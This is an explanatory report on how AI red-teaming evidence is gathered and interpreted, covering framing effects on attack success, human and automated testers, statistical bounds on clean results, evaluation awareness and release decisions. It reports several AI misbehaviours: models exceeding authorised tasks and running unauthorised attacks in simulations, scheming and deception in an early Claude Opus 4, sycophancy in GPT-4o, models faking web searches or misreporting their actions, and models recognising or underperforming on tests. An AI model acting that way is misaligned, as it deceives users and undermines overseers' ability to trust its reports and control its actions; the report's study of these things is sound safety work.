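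UK AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, illustrate another way outsiders can add information. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model went beyond its task in a minority of cases even when the instructions explicitly stated the limits.

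OpenAI already knew about the general danger. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses that attack in connection with OpenAI's own tests. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) classed the model's cyber capability as "Critical" and described stronger protections against harmful actions. UK AISI added an independent test of whether the model would behave this way in a particular setting, and evidence that explicit limits did not always prevent it.

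An outside estimate of how common a harm is may matter as much as the discovery of a new fault, because a developer can know that a harm is possible and still be badly wrong about how often it occurs. UK AISI's result was a new finding only if OpenAI's own tests had not already shown it. The institute called its evaluation new, but OpenAI could have obtained a similar result with a different test.

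### How much rests on the developer's word

The comparisons suggest that a developer using only one method risks missing harms. A fixed test can miss problems that people find, as happened with Anthropic's early safeguard and NIST's travel planner, and a script can produce failures that people rarely encounter. The comparisons don't show that outside red-teamers would find harms missed by a developer that used all these methods itself.

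The named discoveries would support that stronger claim, but almost all the evidence for them comes from developers. Their accounts deserve some weight, because a company knows what its own staff had already found and may be embarrassed to admit that outsiders found a flaw in a safeguard. But companies also benefit from showing that they invite outsiders in and learn from them. They choose which discoveries to describe, and a few good examples could come from an exercise in which nearly every report was a duplicate.

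Developers could publish the missing figure without revealing how any attack works. A company that pays bounties usually rewards only the first person to report a flaw, so it already has to track duplicates. It could also publish the share of valid reports that described something its staff did not know, broken down by severity. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition that the centre ran with partners including the security firm Gray Swan, in which participants tried to develop new attacks on AI models. The organisers of such an event can count how many participants found the same weakness, then ask the developers which weaknesses they had already recorded.

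Until someone publishes such counts, it is reasonable to believe that outside testing sometimes finds harms a developer has missed. This is most likely when the system can do something new or the testers have expertise the developer lacks. The evidence does not show how often this happens, or how many of these harms the developer could have found by testing for longer itself.

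## Does it matter who tests and what they are told?

A developer that wants to find more faults can test for longer, recruit different testers, or rewrite the testers' instructions, which costs almost nothing.

### What the instructions change

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated ones. The instructions to testers ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some covered any bad behaviour and others only one kind, such as security flaws. Some defined each category of harm, while others left testers to decide what counted. Two teams looking for the same harm in the same system may therefore follow almost entirely different instructions.

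Feffer and colleagues tested whether instructions matter, starting with five sets written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version gave only the category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest specified instructions for making a particular poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried every attack on five models that anyone can download, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

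| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% middle, 17.3% narrow |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition of harm may trigger a refusal.

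The effect of more specific instructions depended on the kind of harm. They reduced the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, but raised it for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9% with broad instructions and only about 5% with more specific ones. Feffer and colleagues think the model's safeguards caught explicit requests more easily. A company that tested such a model only for specific dangers could overestimate its resistance to vaguer requests.

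The researchers also found that the organisers' choice of which harm to name in the instructions affected attack success nearly as much as the choice of model to attack. A typical change in the named harm shifted the odds of success, meaning the number of successful attacks for each failed one, by a factor of about 1.24. A typical change of model shifted them by a factor of about 1.31. Starting from a 20% success rate, an increase of that size would raise the rate to about 24% for the change of harm and 25% for the change of model.

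But that comparison holds only for these five models. When the researchers added a much more resistant commercial model, the factor for a typical change of model rose to about 5.7. A change of that size would raise a 20% success rate to about 59% or lower it to about 4%.

The results for examples and definitions are also less certain than one would expect from 20,812 observations. The researchers varied the kind of harm and the level of detail within the instructions, but they did not add or remove examples or definitions. Instead, they compared the two original sets that had examples, Anthropic's and UK AISI's, with the three that didn't, and the two that defined harm, Meta's and UK AISI's, with the other three. Any other difference between the five sets could explain the gaps. When a stronger model wrote the attacks, the two effects were statistically significant in the main test only when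 the researchers did not allow for other differences between the original sets. Length had the clearest effect on the five open models but no significant effect on the commercial model alone.

No people took part as testers either. A person might ignore clumsy wording, lose interest or try something outside the instructions. Google DeepMind's *STAR* study provides some evidence about human testers. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, following instructions assembled by a program. The instructions specified which rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressively to try and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified the group to target.

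The researchers sorted about 4,000 of these conversations by topic, along with similar numbers from Anthropic's crowdworkers and the DEF CON event. Those two exercises gave testers more freedom, but their conversations did not cover a wider range of topics. Anthropic's workers concentrated on requests for help with malicious acts, crime and explicit stories. DEF CON participants often tried to obtain passwords and personal data. *STAR*'s testers mostly wrote about gender, race and medicine, as instructed. The three exercises also differed in their testers, models and incentives, so the instructions may not fully explain these results.

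None of the exercises closely matched the problems that users reported. *STAR* included 3,165 real conversations that users had flagged for undesired behaviour. About 30% concerned advice and recommendations and 13% concerned software or images, compared with 0.8% and 0.1% of conversations in the three exercises combined. Users may flag a reply because it is useless rather than dangerous, but a developer would still want to know why testers so rarely covered those topics. In Anthropic's exercise, Ganguli and colleagues noticed that no tester had tried to make the models write harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on code. The researchers had chosen not to suggest it because they wanted to encourage creativity.

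Specific instructions can also reveal a pattern that broader ones would miss. The chatbot tested in *STAR* was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender. But *STAR* also used instructions that combined race and gender, and found that the chatbot was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

### Finding harm and recognising it

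Ganguli and colleagues estimated each crowdworker's ability to draw out harmful replies and found that some were well above average and others well below it. Part of the difference was effort. The company paid most workers for each batch of five conversations, and some filled their batches with attacks that differed by only a word or two.

These differences did not significantly alter the study's comparisons between models, which the researchers had assigned to workers at random. But they may have affected which faults the workers found. In informal tests, Anthropic's own researchers found successful types of attack that were not in the data they published. This was not a controlled comparison, and the researchers knew their own models well. Still, it suggests that adding more crowdworkers may not make up for their lack of experience.

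*STAR* tested whether people are better at finding harms against their own group. For hate speech and stereotypes, members of the targeted group carried out half the attacks and other people carried out the rest. The success rates of the two sets of attacks did not differ significantly. The study may have missed a small difference, but it doesn't support the idea that belonging to a group makes someone a more effective attacker.

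The result was different for the people who judged the conversations. Raters from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rules in 45% of cases, and other raters in 39%. (One passage gives the second figure as 30%, but the paper's separate results for hate speech and stereotypes are much closer to 39%.) The difference came mainly from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes, they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

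Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Other raters more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more likely to excuse a reply that included a disclaimer. Only 17% of the conversations were rated by both groups, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the conversations they rated.

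A Google dataset avoids that problem because every rater judged the same material. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups to rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same answer. The remaining 104 answered questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. The researchers counted a rater's verdict as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of these questions.

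Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were unsure. Members of the same ethnic group did not always agree, and some groups agreed more than others. Latino raters agreed with each other most on one measure, while white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least on two others. The researchers also found that some demographic characteristics mattered more than others. A developer therefore can't assume that one rater represents everyone of the same age or ethnicity.

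Google's safety specialists disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30% (about 105 conversations), the specialists said the conversation was unsafe and the majority said it was safe. In the other 4% (about 14), it was the other way round. The specialists were partly applying rules they had helped to write, including rules against promoting brands and celebrities, so their stricter verdicts don't necessarily mean that they were better at recognising danger. The majority verdict also hides minority concerns, because a conversation counts as safe if 40 of the 104 raters think it is unsafe and the other 64 think it is safe.

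Testers and reviewers also disagree about whether an attack has worked. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks and compared their ratings with the attacker's. Agreement on the five-point scale was weak, with a kappa of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings.

So using different raters can lead an exercise to report more harm, even if the testers draw out no more harmful replies. Suppose the health chatbot tells an elderly patient that forgetting her tablets is only natural at her age. A young rater may find this kind, while an older one may find it insulting and worry that the patient will stop asking about her memory. If only the older rater marks the reply as harmful, the company learns something new from a conversation it already had.

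### People and machines

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that automation makes red-teaming faster, cheaper, more consistent and more comprehensive. For *Organization Matters* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 people who red-team generative AI. Eleven had high expectations of automated tools but didn't rely on those available to them. One argued that detecting harmful content often requires human thinking.

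Human and automated testers are difficult to compare fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which used both to test safeguards, found both important but warns against simple comparisons. Entrants in open competitions range from experts to beginners. If one entrant in ten breaks a safeguard every time and the others never do, the average human success rate is 10%, but a company that hired the best entrant would get a success rate of 100%.

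Comparing success rates per attempt can also be misleading, because automated attackers often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do. Suppose a person makes 20 attempts on the health chatbot in a day and finds two faults, while a program makes 10,000 attempts in an hour and finds five. The person has a success rate of 10% and the program 0.05%, but the program found more faults in less time. Which is the better tester depends on what an hour of each costs and whether they found different faults.

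In ordinary computer security, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared an AI agent called ARTEMIS with professionals who look for weaknesses in computer systems. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run and another $59, and the two versions found similar numbers of weaknesses. By the study's estimate, a professional earns about $125,000 a year, or roughly $60 an hour, so the cheaper version cost less than a third as much per hour.

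The agent made more false reports than the people did, and someone has to check them. It also tended to report a weakness and move on, whereas the best professionals explored further. On one device, it reported some minor faults but missed a much more serious one. Programs that test AI models could have the same problems, though this is only an analogy. False reports about AI models could be even harder to sort out, because a harmful reply is usually harder to confirm than a security weakness.

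An automated attacker can also succeed often while trying only a narrow range of attacks, as Perez and colleagues' did. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had language models attack the same vulnerable computer system repeatedly. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in completely on 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini on only 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs. Flash-Lite would be more useful for checking whether a known weakness remains, and GPT-4o-mini for looking for unfamiliar routes. Both are small, older models, and different routes may exploit the same underlying weakness.

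The *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) looked for vulnerabilities in an AI agent instead. One elaborate automated tester, running for 180 seconds, found five real attacks, all of one type. Three simpler testers with different strategies found only two attacks, but of different types. Varied strategies may not explain that wider range, because three simple testers using the same strategy for 60 seconds each found three attacks, also of two types. With so few attacks, chance could explain the differences. The study's figures for human red teams come from earlier literature rather than from people testing the same agent.

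These studies support using automation to repeat checks and to search many possibilities cheaply. They don't show that it finds a wider range of harms than people do.

### Do diverse teams find more?

The argument for a diverse team is that its members will find different faults, even if none of them is an unusually good tester. Suppose two similar testers each find ten faults in the health chatbot, but eight are the same, so they find 12 between them. Two testers from different backgrounds find only seven each, but none in common, so they find 14. Comparing the testers' individual success rates would favour the first pair, even though the second pair finds more faults in total.

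*STAR* provides limited evidence about diversity because it compared the success of individual attacks, not the number of different faults that whole teams found. It also told testers which group to target, even directing outsiders to look for stereotypes about Asian women that they might never have thought of themselves. This removed one of the main advantages a diverse team might have, that somebody thinks of a harm the others would overlook.

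Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowdworkers much more freedom, but they collected the demographic data anonymously, so they couldn't connect it to the attacks. The group was also not very varied. Of the 115 workers who completed the survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25.

Much of the case for diversity is therefore inferred from what narrow exercises leave out. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that institutions in wealthier countries create most red-teaming datasets and that most prompts are in English. They argue that if no prompt reflects the experience of young people, migrants or LGBTQ+ people, harms to those groups may go unexamined. This is hard to dispute where testers lack necessary knowledge. For example, a team that speaks only English cannot find out whether the health chatbot gives dangerous advice in Bengali. But a team with more varied backgrounds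 won't necessarily find more faults in every exercise.

Knowledge of a group can also influence an exercise before testing begins. In Singapore's challenge, local specialists put caste on India's list, so other testers could look for it too. *STAR* similarly proposes instructions that name caste instead of race. Affected people might therefore contribute most by deciding what testers should look for and by judging the replies. *Organization Matters* suggests that companies rarely use this opportunity. Few of the red-teamers interviewed for it drew on research with users to decide which harms to consider, though one interviewee described a team that included users alongside professional testers.

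A direct test would give a mixed team and a more uniform team the same system for the same number of hours, let both choose their own targets, and count the distinct faults each found. The same panel would have to judge both teams' results. Otherwise, the mixed team might report more harm only because its members were more likely to recognise it.

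## What does a clean result show?

Even a varied and well-briefed team may test the health chatbot for weeks and find nothing dangerous. The company will want to treat that as a reason to release the chatbot, and can partly calculate how good a reason it is.

### Three illustrative calculations

These calculations use invented figures. Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with the chatbot and none goes wrong. The conversations are independent of one another and representative of those that patients will have. If the chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

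upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials = 3 ÷ 10,000.

At that rate, a billion conversations would include 300,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 300,000.

Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question matters for the chatbot, because if the judge detects only half of the harmful replies, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

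More often, testers do find harms and the company repairs them all. The list of open faults is then empty, but some faults may have escaped everyone. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch carries a mark. This method is called capture-recapture. Suppose one team finds 40 harms in the chatbot and a second team, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40 harms, or 30%. If it has found 30% of all the harms, the total is

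40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different harms, so an estimated 42 remain unfound.

This calculation treats every harm as equally easy to find. If ten of the 12 shared harms are so obvious that any team would find them, then the teams found 30 and 20 of the harder ones, with two in common. That implies 30 × 20 ÷ 2 = 300 harder harms, which raises the total to 310 and leaves 252 unfound.

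Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking, starts from how often testers see each kind of harm. Suppose the testers collect 200 harmful replies and sort them into kinds, and 20 of the replies are the only example of their kind. The estimated chance that the next harmful reply will be of a new kind is

20 ÷ 200 = 10%.

If the 200 replies came from 10,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation will contain a new kind of harm is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2%. With a million conversations a day, about 2,000 would contain a kind of harm that no tester had seen.

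This estimate is very uncertain when the sample is small. Under a general guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an estimate from 200 independent findings is, with 95% confidence, within about 36 percentage points of the true value. The actual error is usually smaller, because the guarantee has to hold however common or rare each kind of harm is.

Red-teaming rarely meets the assumptions behind these calculations. The table shows which way the errors run.

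| What happens in testing | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|
| Testers send many near-copies of one request | The upper bound is too low because there are fewer independent trials; Good-Turing is too low because few findings appear only once |
| Testers attack harder than patients would | The upper bound is too high for ordinary use |
| Testers neglect some uses | All three estimates are too low because they leave out harms in those uses |
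| Some harms are much easier to find than others | Capture-recapture is too low |
| Two teams divide the work between them | Capture-recapture is too high because the teams have few findings in common |
| The company repairs the first team's findings before the second team starts | Capture-recapture is too high for the same reason |
| Testers move on as soon as they have reported a fault | Good-Turing is too high because few findings appear twice |

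A real exercise can break several assumptions at once, and there is no reason to expect the resulting errors to cancel out. The uses that testers neglect are probably the most serious problem, because more testing of the same kind doesn't help. Instructions can steer testers towards a few topics, and Friedler and colleagues say that the 21 fixed challenges at DEF CON ruled out the discovery of "unknown unknowns".

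### When a clean result is strong evidence

A clean result is much better evidence against common faults than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a test with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench. Suppose a company thinks its model gives harmful replies to either 1% or 0.5% of such prompts, and considers the two rates equally likely. On Kaur's figures, 520 harmless replies would reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would reduce it only to about 44%.

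Running more prompts helps only up to a point. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean replies would be weak evidence about harms that occur in fewer than about 1.4 of every 100,000 prompts. For such rare harms, Kaur argues, companies should look for other kinds of evidence instead of using larger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is that rare, since nobody has reliable figures.

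Skilled attackers can provide some of that evidence. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If a model has a 50% chance of being unsafe and the team fails to break it, that chance falls to 10%. A company would need about 4,400 clean replies to learn as much about whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000.

These success rates are hypothetical. A team that often fails to break unsafe models too would provide much weaker evidence, but its report that it "could not break" the chatbot would look the same. A company could find out how good its testers are by first giving them a system with faults it already knows about.

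### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model that refuses a dangerous question once may answer it on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a clean test by estimating each question's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's reply will be harmful. A question that gets a harmful reply three times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.3%, so a single try would probably look safe.

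The researchers then take the ten questions with the highest probabilities. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Statistical theory suggests these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line from a test of 1,000 questions gives a forecast of the score of the most dangerous question among, say, 100,000.

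To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and put them to versions of Claude. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous question were that close. The average error in probability was below two percentage points, but on a logarithmic scale it was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can lead a company to release a model too early.

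Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than judging whole replies. In a smaller test that used whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the most dangerous question would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test questions and later questions came from the same source. Attackers who change their approach after release would break that assumption. The forecasts also depend on only ten values, so an unusual question can shift them. The researchers extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses requires a factor of 100,000.

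Developers who test until the results look good and then stop can also mistake a run of luck for safety. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts Good-Turing estimation to give an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops at any time. The developer can count a failure as new if none of its existing repairs would prevent it. On records of AI agents writing software, the bound was tighter than a standard Good-Turing bound, which is valid for only one check.

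The basic method needs independent tasks drawn from real use, so it suits a company that replays users' tasks better than one that hires people to attack its system. Li and colleagues also give versions for cases where the test tasks differ from real use in a known way or an automated judge makes mistakes. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies similar reasoning to situations that appeared in testing, but too rarely to show whether a system handles them reliably.

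### Predictions compared with real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's predictions about its models before release with how they behaved afterwards. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model. The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

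When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of banned content that both methods covered, replay was right 92% of the time, while OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right only 54% of the time. A model's resistance to difficult prompts was therefore a poor guide to whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in ordinary use.

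Replay predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In the worst case, it predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Even so, the researchers found in a later analysis that replay would have revealed this behaviour before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

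The researchers all worked for OpenAI, and they made most of the predictions after the models were in use. They fixed the predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real rates, but they had changed their method after its release. The sample left out business customers, software developers' own applications and conversations with attached files. Using the same judge before and after release makes the rates comparable, but a harm that the judge cannot recognise would be missing from both. Very rare harms may not appear even in a million replays.

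Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. Their predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

### Differences between the test and the product

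The released version may not be the one that testers saw, and it can keep changing. In OpenAI's study, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer adds to each conversation, may explain some of this variation. A clean result can therefore go out of date even when the model isn't replaced, and an update can introduce a fault that earlier tests could not have caught, as with the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

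Products also add tools and memory to the model. The health chatbot's model might give sound advice in every test, but the product might store the fact that a patient is pregnant and still base its advice on that a year later. Neither the model nor the memory is faulty on its own. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that red teams examine these combinations while a product is still being designed, including what happens when data passes between parts.

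An agent tested with its real tools could delete files or leak data, so Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses, and let it read some online services. A third model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model had none of these resources, the third chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. People or a better model might still have noticed differences.

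Tests of separate conversations also miss harms that build up slowly, such as a patient's growing dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's replay method misses them too because its judge assessed only one reply in each conversation. A company would have to follow the same patients over time to detect such harms.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. It might also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous abilities. A clean result is falsely reassuring if the model is hiding what it can do or would behave worse in real use.

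The table gives recent figures. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2. UK AISI's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 appear in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which cites Anthropic. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives the other Claude figures.

| Model | Sign of recognition | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Labels a finished conversation as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
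| GPT-5.2 | Writes in its reasoning that it is being tested | 1.2–26.8% in tests for scheming and cheating | 0.018% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Identifies a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Identifies a test when asked afterwards | 45.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mentions the test without being asked | 11.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentions the test without being asked | 2.3% | – |
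| Claude Opus 4.7 | Says that it is being tested | About 9% in one alignment test | – |
| A Claude model | Shows internal activity consistent with recognising a test | About 26% of problems in a coding benchmark; 16% in a test of destructive coding | Under 1% |

The percentages come from different tests and methods, so they don't show which company's models are better at recognising tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 but was much better at identifying them, so reading what a model writes isn't enough to tell whether it has recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats written mentions as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without saying so.

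*EvalDetectBench* had 12 models read conversations and judge whether they came from tests or real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can recognize tests when asked, not how often they think about tests unprompted. The source of the real conversations also affected the results, because models tended to find conversations with Claude more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini.

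Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but doesn't always. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In other experiments, the size and direction of the effect differed between models. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

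More realistic tests can reduce the problem. GPT-5.2 seemed to identify most tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, each of their three measures of test recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use. But ordinary conversations contain few of the dangerous requests that red-teamers make, so developers still need other tests, which a model may recognise.

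## Do test findings change what is released?

When testers find a danger, someone still has to act on it. Suppose they find that the health chatbot sometimes recommends a lethal dose of a common painkiller. Unless the company ignores the report, it can respond in four ways.

The developer can fix the model itself, for example by retraining it until it gives the right dose. It can add a safeguard or limit access, perhaps with a filter that blocks questions about doses or a rule that only doctors may use the chatbot. It can also delay the launch, or cancel the release so that the public never gets that version.

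The four often overlap, because a company usually delays a launch to make time for a fix. A filter might take a week to build, while cancelling a release can waste months of training. A company could therefore make hundreds of fixes at its testers' request without ever moving a launch date. It may also act only after launch, by withdrawing a version people already use.

A test finding changes a release only if the company does something it would not otherwise have done, so a filter it had already planned to add does not count. The best evidence that a finding caused a change is a rule, written before the test, that specifies what a given result will trigger. More often, the only evidence is the company's own explanation afterwards.

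### When testers and numbers disagree

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed the problem.

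OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's personality and of abilities such as maths and coding. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In-house experts also talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's responses to two versions of a product.

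The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of their pre-launch tests measured it.

OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update were the experts' impressions, and it released the update. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as it should. They changed its hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

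OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". One likely cause of the sycophancy was that the company had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test also relied partly on those ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people. The experts' unease was vague, but it was more valuable than it seemed because they weren't judging whether users liked the replies.

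This is easier to see in hindsight. Suppose the health chatbot's testers feel uneasy about four of its next ten updates, and only one of the four turns out to be harmful. Blocking all four would stop the harmful update but also hold back three harmless ones. That may be a good trade, but nobody can judge it without knowing how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates, and OpenAI did not publish that figure.

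OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. The experts' finding did not affect the release they were testing, but it helped change how OpenAI reviewed later ones.

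### Changes to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a clearer case of a finding leading to an added safeguard. The company's policy sets protection levels, called AI Safety Levels, that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model to trigger Level 3, after safety evaluators found it might help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said someone could try to make a more dangerous version of the flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

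Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stricter protections. Because its policy already tied dangerous abilities to stronger safeguards, this is better evidence that test findings affected the release than an explanation given afterward would be. The evidence is weaker, though, if Anthropic can rewrite its own policy before the results come in. In 2023, the company promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. Obsolete points out that Anthropic released Opus 4 without publishing the detailed Level 4 warning tests included in that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did set thresholds for Level 4.

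Apollo Research, an outside tester, raised a different concern about an early version of the same model. It found that the model schemed and deceived so often, in situations where deception helped it reach a goal, that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version to the public or to its own staff. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. It wrote that its own tests had found similar problems and that it had largely corrected them in the version it released.

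Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about, but Apollo's advice may not have been the reason. Companies rarely intend to release an early version, and Anthropic's staff already had evidence of the problem, so they might have made the same corrections anyway. The company also relied on its own tests to conclude that the final version was better, so readers had no outside check on the corrections.

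### A cancelled release and several delays

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks its users had authorised without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on outside tools when doing so was unsafe.

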